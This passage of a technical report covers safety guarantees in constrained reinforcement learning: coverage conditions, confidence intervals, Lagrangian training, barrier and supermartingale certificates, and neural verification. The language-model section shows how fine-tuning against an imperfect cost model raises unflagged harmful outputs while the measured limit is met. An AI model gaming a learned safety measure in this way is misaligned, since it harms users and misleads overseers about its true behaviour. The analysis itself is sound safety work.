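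Theorists distinguish two levels of coverage. Full coverage requires C to hold for every policy, so the data must include all the dangerous situations that a bad policy could reach. Offline learning is supposed to avoid collecting such data. Partial coverage requires C to hold only for an optimal policy. Many algorithms for constrained problems need full coverage because they adjust λ using the estimated costs of intermediate policies, which may stray far from the data.

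Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Efficient*, use the linear program over ratios to get by with partial coverage, including for convex constraints. They allow small violations of the flow constraints and the cost limit, which shrink as data accumulate. Their theorem has three further conditions:

- the chosen class of functions contains the optimal ratios
- a second class contains functions that can measure any candidate's total flow violation
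- all these functions stay below a known bound B.

Extracting the policy also requires the action probabilities of the recorded policy. With high probability, the extracted policy then exceeds its limit by at most about

6B √(2 log N) / ((1−γ) √n)

for n recorded steps, apart from an optimization error. Here cost is normalized by 1−γ and has a slope of at most 1, and N grows with the size of the two function classes. With γ = 0.9, B = 2 and log N = 20, keeping the excess below 0.01 takes about 5.8 billion steps. The machine's normalized limit is 0.09, so even this excess is a ninth of the allowance. Counting outcomes earlier took 740 trials of "fast" to certify a policy with no excess at all, although it also relied on knowing that "slow" is harmless. The new bound covers far more general problems and is probably loose, but it is not one that an operator could use directly.

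Ko and colleagues do not need to know the recorded policy's probabilities, but they assume that some policy meets the limits with a margin, and that one class of functions contains every candidate policy's value functions for reward and for certain combinations of reward and cost. The solution of the combined problem is a saddle point, where neither the policy and its ratios nor the dual variables can improve within their classes. They show that it can be too weak to assume only that these classes contain an optimal policy, its visit counts and the optimal value functions, because a worse policy can also be a saddle point. Under the stronger assumption, every saddle point is optimal. Their algorithm's cost error is then proportional to C/√n, up to logarithmic factors, and it needs an upper bound on C in advance.

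Nobody can confirm from the dataset alone that a network class contains the right functions. The theorems also assume that the data cover an optimal policy, but an operator who wants to verify a particular policy needs data that cover that policy.

### Confidence intervals for cost

In *CoinDICE*, Dai, Nachum and colleagues (2020) estimate an interval for the value of a given policy. They consider every reweighting of the n recorded steps within a divergence of ξ/n from equal weights, where ξ is 3.84 for 95% confidence. Unlike in COptiDICE, they solve the linear program for new ratios under each reweighting. The lowest and highest resulting values are the ends of the interval. With the machine's 1,000 recorded steps, the best permitted policy would have an interval of roughly 0.82 to 0.98, so the data could not show that the policy meets its limit of 0.9.

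The interval's coverage approaches 95% as n grows if the samples are independent, the program has a unique solution and the chosen features can represent the policy's value function exactly. Dai and colleagues prove that if the features cannot represent it exactly, then apart from sampling error the estimate can only be too high, by at most twice the error of the best fit. An overestimate is the safer error when the value is a cost. But if the true ratios lie outside the network's class, the highest value may be too low.

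Dai and colleagues also give a guarantee for finite samples, which depends on the complexity of the functions used. For the simplest classes and 1,000 samples, it requires a ξ of about 350 even if we ignore its constants, which makes the interval more than nine times as wide as the large-sample one. For a network with thousands of parameters, the guarantee would be useless. Dai and colleagues call the bound conservative and use the large-sample version in their experiments.

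Those experiments used 200 datasets per setting to measure how often the interval contained the true value. On two small finite problems, coverage was close to the intended level, and the intervals were narrower than those from importance sampling. Coverage was worse on a simulated robot arm with a neural network. The "true value" in that case was the median estimate of many networks trained on recorded data, so an error common to all the networks would not have shown up.

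Rare failures cause a more basic problem, because reweighting cannot add an outcome that is missing from the data. If "fast" breaks the machine once in a thousand uses, there is a 67% chance that 400 trials contain no break. Without any recorded repairs, every reweighting gives a cost of zero, so the interval contains only zero. The earlier intervals for transition probabilities do not have this flaw.

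The interval also assumes that the policy was chosen without looking at the data. Suppose an operator tests 20 policies that all slightly exceed the limit, using independent data and a 95% upper bound for each. The chance that at least one passes is about 64%. An optimizer searches through far more than 20 policies, so the operator should keep some recorded runs out of training and use them to test only the final policy.

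## Does training with Lagrange multipliers produce a policy that meets the constraint?

Most constrained reinforcement learning with neural networks never solves a linear program. It uses primal-dual training, which repeats two steps:

- improve the policy on the combined reward r − λc
- replace λ with max(0, λ + η(cost − d)), where η is a step size.

The first step is ordinary reinforcement learning, so any existing algorithm can carry it out. The second step raises λ while the policy's cost exceeds the limit and lowers λ otherwise.

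If the first step always finds the best policy for the current λ, the procedure is called dual descent. It minimizes the dual function D(λ), which is the highest value of reward − λ(cost − d) over all policies. D is convex and has one variable per limit, however large the policy is. For the machine, D(λ) is 13.79 − 2.20λ up to λ = 11/9 and 10 + 0.9λ after that, so its minimum is 11.1, the best permitted reward.

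### Zero duality gap

In a finite model, strong duality for linear programs guarantees this agreement between the lowest D and the best permitted reward. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved the same result for continuous states and actions, provided that rewards are bounded and some policy meets the limits with a margin. In their proof, averaging the occupancy measures of the best policies for two limits gives a policy that meets the limit halfway between them and earns the average of their rewards. The best reward is therefore a concave function of the limits, which is enough for strong duality.

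A neural network can represent only some policies. Suppose that for every policy, the network can match its action probabilities with a total absolute error of at most ε in each state. Let R and C be the largest immediate reward and cost in absolute value. For one limit, the lowest value of the network's dual function is then below the true optimum by at most

(R + λ′C) ε / (1−γ)²,

where λ′ is the optimal multiplier after tightening the limit by Cε/(1−γ)². (The published theorem has 1−γ in place of its square. That is correct for values multiplied by 1−γ, but too small for the totals it defines.) For the machine, ε = 0.001 gives a gap of at most 0.32. With ε = 0.01, the tightening is 1, more than the whole limit of 0.9, so the theorem gives no useful bound. Paternain and colleagues also note that the networks used in practice usually output only the mean and perhaps the variance of a distribution,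 so they cannot approximate every policy.

This result shows that some λ gives the right optimal value, but not that training will find a policy that achieves it. Computing D(λ) for even one λ requires finding the best policy for a nonconvex problem, and the convergence theorem of Paternain and colleagues assumes that the learning algorithm always comes within a fixed error of the optimum. An algorithm that falls short also underestimates D(λ). If training at λ = 0 got stuck at "always slow", the estimate of D(0) would be 10, which is below the 11.1 that a permitted policy can earn and therefore not an upper bound.

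Strong duality can also fail when the transition probabilities are uncertain and the constraint must hold in the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a positive duality gap, which disappears when the upper and lower bounds on the uncertain probability are equal.

### Why the policies keep switching

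Even if dual descent finds the optimal multiplier, λ = 11/9, that value does not determine how often to run the machine fast, because all policies tie there, as before. Below 11/9 the best policy is "always fast", with a cost of 3.10, and above it the best policy is "always slow", with a cost of 0.

Starting from λ = 0 with η = 0.1, dual descent picks "always fast" for six rounds, which raises λ to 1.32. Two rounds of "always slow" lower it to 1.14, the next fast round raises it to 1.36, and dual descent keeps switching between the two policies indefinitely. In the long run, about 29% of rounds are fast. Each round changes λ by 0.1 times the excess cost, so λ is 0.1 times the total excess so far. Since λ never rises above 1.45, the average cost over 1,000 rounds exceeds the limit by less than 0.015. But the policy in each round either has more than three times the permitted cost or gives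 up the whole benefit of running fast.

In other problems, none of the policies that training produces meets all the constraints. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and otherwise as much time as possible in the corridor between them. From the corridor it must enter one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the corridor. Choosing each available move with probability 1/2 is optimal. If the multipliers both equal 1, every policy maximizes the Lagrangian. Otherwise, the policy that maximizes it is usually to stay in one region forever or to spend half the time in the corridor, each of which violates at least one constraint.

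Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' remedy is to keep adjusting the multipliers after deployment. The policy takes the multipliers as an extra input, so it learns in advance how to act for each value. When the robot has spent too little time in a region, that region's multiplier rises until the robot goes there. They prove that, under their sampling assumptions, the long-run averages within a single run meet the limits with probability 1. In a test with four regions, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements.

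That is stronger than a limit on the average over runs, but it applies only to long-run averages. A discounted cost depends mostly on the early steps, when the multipliers start at zero and the limits don't affect the policy. A certificate would also have to include the multipliers in the state.

The policy still switches when it is trained by small gradient steps instead of by finding the best response. In one simulation of the two-region task, a multiplier passed its switching value after about 382,000 rollouts, but the policy did not change until about 390,000. The multiplier kept growing in the meantime, which made the temporary violations larger.

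### Averaging the policies

Storing thousands of training policies to deploy their mixture is impractical, and averaging them into a single policy can violate the constraint if done the wrong way. For the machine, averaging the policies' action probabilities gives a policy that runs fast 29% of the time and has a cost of 1.15, which is over the limit. Averaging the visit counts and extracting a policy gives the correct probability of 22%, because the counts give less weight to "always fast", which spends less time in the working state than "always slow" does.

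This is a reason to train on visit counts directly. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* does this and tightens the limit slightly, so that optimization errors do not push the final policy over the original limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Framework Under a Linear Programming Formulation*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, presents a stochastic primal-dual algorithm for the same linear program and reports near-optimal rewards, consistently met constraints and less sensitivity to settings than standard methods. However, good test results do not show that the learned counts satisfy the flow constraints.

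### Damping the oscillation

A different approach is to change the updates so that the final policy itself converges. The machine shows how this works if we treat x(fast) as the unknown. The quantity that one step tries to raise and the other to lower is

10 + 0.55 x(fast) − λ(0.45 x(fast) − 0.9).

The solution is x(fast) = 2 and λ = 11/9. If training updates both variables at once with small gradient steps, the variables circle this point. Each step multiplies their squared distance from it by 1 + (0.45η)², where η is the step size, so the circle widens until the variables reach their bounds. With η = 0.1, a full turn takes about 140 steps and widens the circle by 15%.

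Optimistic methods use a prediction of the next gradient at each step, calculated as twice the current gradient minus the previous one. With the same step size, the circle now shrinks by about 13% per turn, and the variables converge to the exact solution.

Regularization adds terms that pull the variables inward. If we subtract (τ/2) x(fast)² and add (τ/2) λ², with τ = 0.01 and η = 0.05, the distance to the new solution halves about every 2,800 steps. With η = 0.1, the distance would still grow slightly. The new solution has a cost of 0.912, which is slightly above the limit. The multiplier stops changing only when the excess cost equals τλ, so a regularized method with a positive multiplier settles above the limit unless the designer tightens the limit first. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* proves that with a suitably tightened limit, the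 final policy does not violate the original constraint.

Published methods usually apply the quadratic term to λ and reward the policy for entropy, that is, for choosing its actions more randomly. This reward gives each λ a unique best policy, which changes smoothly with λ. With an entropy weight of 0.01, the machine's best policy has a cost of 0.90 at λ = 1.248 and 1.84 at λ = 1.215. The cost no longer jumps, but an error of less than 3% in λ still doubles it.

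Because of this sensitivity, the guarantees hold only after many steps. The next table gives the number of steps after which the final policy is within ε of the best reward and exceeds the limit by at most ε. It leaves out constants and logarithms, which can be large.

| Method | Steps | For ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| regularized primal-dual (2023) | 1/ε⁶ | 10¹² |
| dual descent, solving for the policy each time (October 2026) | 1/ε² | 10⁴ |
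| one policy update per multiplier update (October 2026) | 1/ε⁵ | 10¹⁰ |
| the same, with a well-trained first policy (October 2026) | 1/ε³·⁵ | 10⁷ |

The 2026 results come from *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*. Its algorithms do not require every state to be a possible starting state, as most earlier analyses did. They rely on the fact that a small change in λ changes the best policy only slightly, so a policy that starts close to the best one can stay close with a single update per round. Using K policy updates per round lowers the exponent to 2 + 3/2ᴷ, which is 2.75 for two updates.

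The optimistic method from 2023 is much faster in theory, since the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. But its rate depends on constants that nobody knows in advance, and its theorem requires every state to have a positive starting probability. The theorem does not apply to the machine, which never starts broken.

These results mostly assume that the algorithm can compute each policy's value exactly. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) proves last-iterate convergence under this assumption for any number of constraints. For finite models that have to be learned, Tran and colleagues calculate that that paper's analysis implies about 1/ε¹⁴ episodes, and they reduce this to 1/ε⁶. Much of the improvement comes from setting τ proportional to ε instead of ε², which they can do because the excess cost is τλ and they can bound λ independently of ε.

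Their algorithm also works with function approximation, but an error in fitting the policy leaves a permanent error in the result. If a is the fitting error per update, H the number of steps per episode and ξ the safest policy's margin, both the lost reward and the violation may include a term of

H^(5/3) (a/ξ)^(1/3), up to constants and logarithms.

With H = 10 and ξ = 1, keeping this term below 0.1 requires a fitting error of about one in a hundred million. Tran and colleagues tested the method on a small synthetic problem, where regularization greatly reduced the oscillation. They leave neural networks and continuous actions to future work.

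Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use no learned multiplier. They prove that if every unconstrained optimum breaks the limit, every constrained optimum has a cost exactly equal to the limit. Their update therefore improves reward in directions that leave the cost unchanged, and separately moves the cost toward the limit from either side. Aiming for the limit is sensible for reward but awkward for verification, because a policy exactly at the limit fails its check if rounding raises its computed cost even slightly.

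### Counting every violation

Convergence of the final policy does not limit the harm done during training. Efroni and colleagues' linear programming method bounds the sum of all violations without letting cautious episodes cancel dangerous ones. They left open whether any multiplier method could do the same.

Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, partly settled the question with an augmented Lagrangian, which makes the penalty quadratic. In terms of reward, each round maximizes

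reward − (1/2η) max(0, λ + η(cost − d))².

With η = 1 and λ = 0, the best policy for the machine has a cost of 2.12. The update then raises λ to exactly 11/9, and the next policy has a cost of exactly 0.9. The squared term breaks the tie because costs above and below 0.9 now both score lower. The objective is no longer linear in the visit counts, so each round requires solving a series of ordinary decision problems, much like the tangent method for convex objectives.

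When the model is unknown, their algorithm first repeats a policy known to be safe by a known margin, then explores optimistically. The sum of violations over K episodes grows as √K. Ignoring constants, the violations over a million episodes therefore total at most 1,000, so at most 10,000 episodes can exceed the limit by 0.1 or more. The bound does not show which episodes these are, and the method needs a finite model.

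### Putting a supersolution into the update

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the certificate during training to avoid unsafe intermediate policies. They start from a policy that meets the limit and construct a supersolution L for it, which they call a Lyapunov function, so that L's starting value is at most d. The next policy can be any that also passes the supersolution test with L. Every such policy meets the limit, for the same reason that one certificate can cover many policies.

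The baseline's own cost function is a valid L, but it may leave no room for improvement. For "always slow" it is 0 in the working state, which rules out ever running fast. Chow and colleagues therefore add an extra cost at each step to use up the remaining allowance. In the machine example, an extra 0.09 per step gives L(working) = 0.9 and L(broken) = 1.9. The test for the working state is then

0.9 ≥ 0.81 + 0.45p,

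where p is the probability of running fast, so p can be as high as 0.2. Repeating the construction from this new policy allows 0.218, and a third round allows 0.2196, close to the optimum of 0.2198. Every policy along the way is within the limit and comes with a proof.

In general, the permitted set is certain to contain an optimal policy only if the baseline is close enough to an optimal policy. Safety requires the inequality to hold in every state, whether or not the baseline meets this condition. For large or unknown models, Chow and colleagues combine the method with deep reinforcement learning, and the guarantee then depends on the accuracy of the learned L. If a network estimated L(broken) as 1.7 instead of 1.9, the test would allow p = 0.25, and the true cost would be 1.01. Bounding the largest error over all states would repair the proof, but a low average training error does not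 provide such a bound.

### Language models

A language model is also a policy. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the transition is known exactly because it just appends that token to the text. There are far too many possible texts to list in a table, so fine-tuning methods usually treat a whole response as one action.

The Safe RLHF method adds a cost limit to reinforcement learning from human feedback. As *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) describes it, the method trains a reward model and a cost model, then fine-tunes the language model on the learned reward minus λ times the learned cost. Fine-tuning usually also penalizes divergence from a reference model, with some weight β. For a fixed λ, the best policy then has a formula: it multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp((r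 − λc)/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. The dual function has a formula too:

D(λ) = λd + β × (average over prompts of log E[exp((r − λc)/β)]),

where the expectation is over the reference model's responses. This is a convex function with one variable per limit, and it can be estimated by scoring sampled responses. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) uses this to find λ first and then fine-tune once with λ fixed.

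Here the divergence penalty breaks the ties between policies that made fixing λ useless for the machine. Suppose half the reference model's responses are harmful, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and both are 0 for the rest. With β = 0.5 and a cost limit of 0.1, solving the dual gives λ = 2.10, and the unique best policy produces harmful responses exactly 10% of the time.

The remaining difficulty is training a network to match this policy. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) argues that a real network may be unable to represent the ideal distribution. It uses optimistic updates instead, and proves that the final policy converges to an optimum if any distribution is allowed, but only to a neighborhood of an optimum if the policy is parameterized. The 2025 method uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns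 from pairs of responses without a separate reward model. This reduces the number of models to train from three to two. The method also has bounds on lost reward and constraint violation.

In all this work the limit applies to a learned measure of cost, and optimization favors whatever that measure misses. Suppose that in the example above the cost model overlooks one harmful response in fifty, so that 49% of the reference responses are harmful and flagged, 1% are harmful and unflagged, and 50% are harmless. Solving the same problem still gives a flagged rate of 10%, but the unflagged harmful responses incur no penalty, and their share grows from 1% to 11.6%. The true rate of harm is then 21.6%, more than twice the limit, although the learned cost meets the limit exactly. The 2024 paper acknowledges that reward and safety models are imperfect and suggests robust versions as future work.

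The limit is also an average over prompts, so a model allowed to respond harmfully 1% of the time could do so every time for 1% of prompts and still meet the limit. If costs lie between 0 and 1, testers could estimate the trained model's average cost to within about 0.014, with 95% confidence, from 10,000 independently sampled prompts and its responses. The test is valid however the model was trained, but its result applies only to the prompt distribution and measure of harm used.

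## Can certificates be found for continuous and high-dimensional states?

A car's position and speed can take any value in a range, so no table can list its states. A certificate can still exist, because one formula can cover infinitely many states. Suppose a car is y decimeters from the center of its lane, and at each step steering and gusts multiply y by 0.5 or 1.1 with equal probability. Let each step cost y², with γ = 0.9. The expected next y² is 0.73 times the current one, so u(y) = 2.92y² is a supersolution:

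2.92y² ≥ y² + 0.9 × 0.73 × 2.92y² = 2.918y².

The expected discounted cost from any y is therefore at most 2.92y². The proof for finite models also works here, because u is never negative, so the leftover term after n substitutions can be dropped.

### Measures and functions

The car will almost never return to exactly the same position, so visit counts now belong to regions instead of single states. For every region B of the state space, the flow constraint is

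visits to B = ρ(B) + γ ∫ P(B|s,a) dx(s,a),

where the integral replaces the sum over states and actions. An assignment of counts to regions is called a measure, which is where the occupancy measure gets its name. On the dual side, V must satisfy the same inequality as before, but now at infinitely many states and actions.

Both programs are infinite-dimensional. Onésimo Hernández-Lerma and Jean Lasserre developed much of their theory in the 1990s. *From Infinite to Finite Programs* (Mohajerin Esfahani, Sutter and colleagues, 2017) uses the version for long-run averages, where each cost limit again adds one multiplier. It assumes that the set of states and actions is closed and bounded, and that costs and transition probabilities change gradually across states. Strong duality needs further conditions, but a certificate relies only on weak duality, which holds as before.

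No computer can solve these programs directly. Hernández-Lerma and Lasserre also proposed finite approximations that converge to the right answer, but *Approximations of countably-infinite linear programs over bounded measure spaces* (2018) points out that these approximations have no error bounds. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues restrict V to a weighted sum of basis functions, limit the size of the weights, and bound the resulting error explicitly. The restricted program has finitely many unknowns but infinitely many inequalities, and the main difficulty is proving that all of them hold.

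### Barriers and supermartingales

Suppose the car fails if y ever reaches 10, a meter from the center. With no discounting and a cost of 1 for entering the unsafe region, a supersolution is a nonnegative function that satisfies two conditions. It is at least 1 in the unsafe region, and everywhere else its expected next value is no higher than its current value. A process whose expected next value never exceeds its current value is called a supermartingale. The function's value at the starting state is an upper bound on the probability that the car ever fails.

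For the car, powers of y/10 are natural candidates. They equal 1 at y = 10, and their bounds from a start at y = 1 are:

| Function | Expected next value, as a multiple of the current one | Proven chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| (y/10)² | 0.730 | at most 1 in 100 |
| (y/10)⁴ | 0.763 | at most 1 in 10,000 |
| (y/10)⁶ | 0.894 | at most 1 in 1,000,000 |
| (y/10)⁸ | 1.074 | none |

The power 7.2 also passes and proves a chance of at most 1 in 16 million, but it is not a polynomial.

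Researchers call such functions stochastic barrier certificates. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, use a version that also proves the system reaches a goal. Their function V is nonnegative, at most 1 at every starting state and at least β in the unsafe region. Its expected value strictly falls with each step from any state outside the goal and the unsafe region. The system then reaches the goal before the unsafe region with probability at least 1 − 1/β. Dividing V by β gives the supersolution for failure.

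Control barrier functions are the counterpart for systems without randomness. Such a function B is negative at every unsafe state, and wherever B ≥ 0, some permitted control keeps it from falling below zero. If the controller always uses such a control, a system that starts where B ≥ 0 stays there. For that controller, the function equal to 0 inside this region and 1 outside is a supersolution, which proves that the failure probability is zero from any state in the region. Barriers and supermartingales therefore both give feasible points on the function side of the linear program.

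### Sums of squares

To search for a polynomial certificate, we let u be a polynomial with unknown coefficients. If the dynamics are also polynomial, subtracting the right side of each supersolution inequality from the left gives a polynomial whose coefficients depend linearly on the unknown ones. This polynomial must be nonnegative at every state, which is hard to decide in general. But it is enough to write it as a sum of squares, because a sum of squares is never negative.

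Take y⁴ − y² + 1. We can write it as a table of products of the monomials 1, y and y²:

| | 1 | y | y² |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 0 | a |
| **y** | 0 | −1 − 2a | 0 |
| **y²** | a | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying each entry by its row and column labels and adding up gives the same polynomial for every a, because y² can arise as y × y or as 1 × y². With a = 0, the negative entry in the middle prevents us from reading off a sum of squares. With a = −1, the matrix is positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues, and it gives

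y⁴ − y² + 1 = (y² − 1)² + y².

A semidefinite program is a linear program that also requires certain matrices of unknowns to be positive semidefinite. The solver can therefore find the coefficients of u and free entries like a at the same time.

Most inequalities have to hold only in part of the state space. The polynomial 1 − y is negative for y > 1, but on the interval from −1 to 1 we can prove that it is nonnegative by writing

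1 − y = ½(1 − y)² + ½(1 − y²),

since 1 − y² is nonnegative there. In general, the solver looks for sums of squares to multiply the polynomials that define the region.

Raising the degree allows more certificates and tighter bounds. The resulting sequence of programs is called the moment and sum-of-squares hierarchy. The moments are the unknowns on the measure side, where averages of monomials replace visit counts. A semidefinite condition rules out combinations such as an average of 1 for y and 0.5 for y², which would require a negative variance. At any fixed degree, some impossible lists of moments still satisfy the constraints, just as false visit counts do when there are too few basis functions. These lists can loosen a bound, but it remains valid.

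The matrices grow quickly with the number of state variables. With n variables and all monomials up to degree d, a matrix has (n+d)!/(n! d!) rows:

| State variables | Rows for monomials up to degree 4 |
|---|---|
| 4 | 70 |
| 10 | 1,001 |
| 20 | 10,626 |

Miller, Tacchi and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Peak Value-at-Risk Estimation of Stochastic Processes using Occupation Measures* that the work per solver iteration grows as about n⁶ᵈ, where n is the number of variables. With d = 4, doubling n would multiply the work by about 17 million.

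Semidefinite solvers also use floating-point arithmetic, so the two sides of the identity match only approximately. If all the matrix's eigenvalues are clearly positive, small corrections can make the identity exact. A checker can then verify it by multiplying out the squares using fractions.

### Bounds on peak risk

Miller and colleagues use this hierarchy to bound risk at the worst moment of a run. For example, an engineer may want a height that an aircraft has at most a 5% chance of exceeding at any time during a flight. They bound this height, called the value-at-risk, by the corresponding CVaR, which gives a linear program over measures. As with the finite certificates for CVaR, the bound on the function side is a threshold η plus the starting value of a function whose expected value never rises. That function must be at least max(0, height − η)/α at all times.

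The next table compares their bounds with estimates from 50,000 simulated runs. The first system has three state variables and runs in continuous time, and the second has two state variables and takes ten discrete steps.

| System | Worst fraction α | Bound, degree 4 | Bound, degree 8 | Bound, degree 12 | Simulated CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| three variables | 15% | 1.452 | 1.025 | 0.973 | 0.792 |
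| three variables | 5% | 1.848 | 1.129 | 1.033 | 0.816 |
| two variables | 15% | 1.500 | 1.097 | 1.066 | 1.029 |
| two variables | 5% | 1.500 | 1.229 | 1.154 | 1.109 |

In the second system the quantity cannot exceed 1.5 anywhere in the state space, so the degree-4 bounds add no information. At degree 12 the bounds are 4% above the simulated values for that system and 23% to 27% above them for the first. Some of this gap may never close, because the measures also describe rules in which the chosen time depends on the run so far, and these can give a higher risk than any fixed time.

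For the three-variable system and α = 15%, the solver took 0.4 seconds at degree 4 and 36 seconds at degree 12. None of the examples has more than three state variables. *Worst-Case Probability Bounds for Finite-Horizon Safety under Moment Uncertainty* (2026) covers starting distributions that are only partly known. It notes that an earlier linear program over measures had been tested only on very small academic examples.

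### Neural networks as certificates

Sum-of-squares methods generally need polynomial dynamics and a good choice of monomials. A neural network can represent many more functions, but proving an inequality about it is harder. Mathias Lechner, Đorđe Žikelić, Krishnendu Chatterjee and Thomas Henzinger use a learner that trains a network to satisfy the supermartingale conditions at sampled states, and a verifier that then searches the whole region for violations. Any violation it finds becomes new training data. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes the same division of labor, in which the learner needs only samples but the verifier needs full knowledge of the model. *LLM2Cert* (2026) uses language models to propose the certificates instead.

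A common way to verify a network is to divide the state space into cells and prove the inequality for each. For example, if V = y² for the car and its goal is to get within 0.5 of the center before reaching a distance of 10, V must exceed its expected next value between these two distances. It does so by 0.27y². This margin is at least 0.0675 and changes by at most 5.4 per unit of y, which is a Lipschitz bound. Checking the midpoint of a cell therefore proves the inequality for every point within 0.0125 of that point, so 380 equal cells cover the region.

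Interval arithmetic calculates with a whole cell at once. For y between a and b, the current value is at least a² and the expected next value is at most 0.73b², so the cell passes if b is less than 1.17 times a. Twenty cells of increasing width are then enough. With five variables, 20 cells per variable would still make 3.2 million cells, and 380 per variable would make about eight trillion.

Interval arithmetic can also be too pessimistic, because it ignores that several terms depend on the same variable. For y between 1 and 2, it places y − 0.9y between −0.8 and 1.1, although the true range is 0.1 to 0.2. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, keep track of this dependence by bounding the network and its slopes with linear functions of the state. They split cells that fail and check them again.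 This let them verify larger networks than methods based on SMT solvers, which reason about the exact nonlinear formulas. They still name network size and the number of state variables as the two main bottlenecks.

Kong and colleagues build the verifier into training. Their loss function adds up the worst possible violation in every cell, according to interval bounds, so a loss of zero is itself a proof. They split the cells with the largest violations and merge neighbors that pass easily. On a family of random processes that keeps the same structure as variables are added, they proved a probability of at least 0.95 in each of these cases:

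| State variables | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |

An earlier method ran out of memory at three variables. The largest system for which they report a complete proof has five variables and linear drift. When they trained a controller together with its certificate, the largest systems had three variables. One of these, a model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft changing from hover to forward flight, took 23 hours. The proven probability was again 0.95, the threshold they had set, and every simulated run succeeded.

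The value network that reinforcement learning already trains could serve as a candidate certificate. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can work, including for continuous states, when a policy meets a temporal-logic requirement with probability 1. Suppose a robot must keep returning to its charger and earns a reward of 1 there and 0 elsewhere. Its value V rises on average as it approaches the charger, so 1/(1−γ) − V falls on average and is a supermartingale away from the charger.

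However, the required drop can be very small. If the robot needs at most H steps on average to return, V is guaranteed to rise by only (1−γ)γᴴ⁻¹ per step. For γ = 0.99 and H = 100, this is 0.0037, while V can be as high as 100. An error of 0.002 in the learned values could hide the rise. Abate and colleagues tested the idea on finite grid worlds and computed the values by solving equations, so they avoided learning errors.

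### Guarantees from samples

Sampling avoids the grid but gives a weaker result. In a second method, Kong and colleagues keep every layer of a trained network fixed except the last. The network is then a weighted sum of basis functions, and the conditions at sampled states form a linear program, much like constraint sampling in approximate linear programming. With d weights and N samples, the conditions hold with confidence 1 − δ except on a set of probability at most

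ε = 2 (ln(1/δ) + d) / N.

This bound does not depend on the number of state variables. For a ten-variable system, a million samples gave ε = 0.013% with δ = 10⁻⁹, in 94 seconds. Applying the formula to these figures gives roughly 45 weights in the last layer.

If the samples are uniform over a ten-dimensional cube, the exception, 0.013% of the volume, can be a smaller cube that spans 41% of the width in every direction. The policy might pass through it on every run. The reported success probability of 0.999994 is valid only if the conditions also hold in that smaller cube, which the method does not prove.

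Sampling whole runs avoids this problem. Singh and Easwaran (2024), in *PAS*, run a fixed policy in a simulator and fit a linear barrier around the states it visits. They use scenario optimization, which replaces a condition on all possible runs with the same condition on N independent ones. With a chosen confidence, the discounted cost of a new run then stays below a limit with probability at least 1 − ε, so the bound covers single runs and not just the average. The method needs no transition probabilities, but the guarantee applies only to runs of the same policy, from the same starting distribution, in the same simulator.

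This guarantee covers only costs incurred inside the barrier region. Training discourages runs from leaving the region but does not rule it out, so a run could incur further costs outside. Checking the full cost of about 3,000 independent runs, as in the earlier test of sampled states, would include those costs and need no barrier.

Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, learn a model of the dynamics and measure how far real runs differ from its predictions. They use conformal prediction to turn these errors into a margin. If 1,000 past errors and a new one are equally likely to appear in any order, the new one is no larger than the 901st smallest past error with probability at least 90%. They add such margins around the predicted path to form a tube that should contain the whole run, and the verifier checks whether the tube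 avoids the unsafe region.

With 1,000 runs to set the margins and 2,000 more starting states to test, their theorem gives a probability of staying safe of at least

(p − 0.03) × 0.9 × 0.95,

where p is the fraction of tested starts whose tubes are safe. Even if every tube passes, the result is only 0.83. If the 1,000 earlier runs were all safe, they would already show, with 95% confidence, that at most 0.3% of runs fail. The tubes are more useful for training, because they show which predicted states come too close to danger.

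The theorem also assumes that the tube is 90% reliable from every starting state, but standard conformal prediction guarantees this only on average over starting states. The errors could all occur in the same tenth of starting states. Subtracting 0.1 instead of multiplying by 0.9 avoids this assumption, and the bound hardly changes when p is close to 1.

Ma and colleagues applied the method to tasks with up to 72 variables. On tasks with fewer variables, they also applied it to policy networks with three hidden layers of 256 units. The guarantees cover short periods. For balancing a pole on a cart, they proved that their policy had a high probability of staying safe through at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds of simulated time.

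| Method | What it guarantees | Distribution | Most variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues, every cell checked | the goal is reached safely with probability at least 0.95 | the model's own noise, from every permitted start | 5 |
| Kong and colleagues, sampled states | the certificate's conditions hold at all but a fraction ε of states | the chosen distribution over states | 10 |
| Ma and colleagues | a new run stays safe for K steps with probability up to 0.83 | starting states and dynamics like those in the calibration runs | 72 |

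### Images and text

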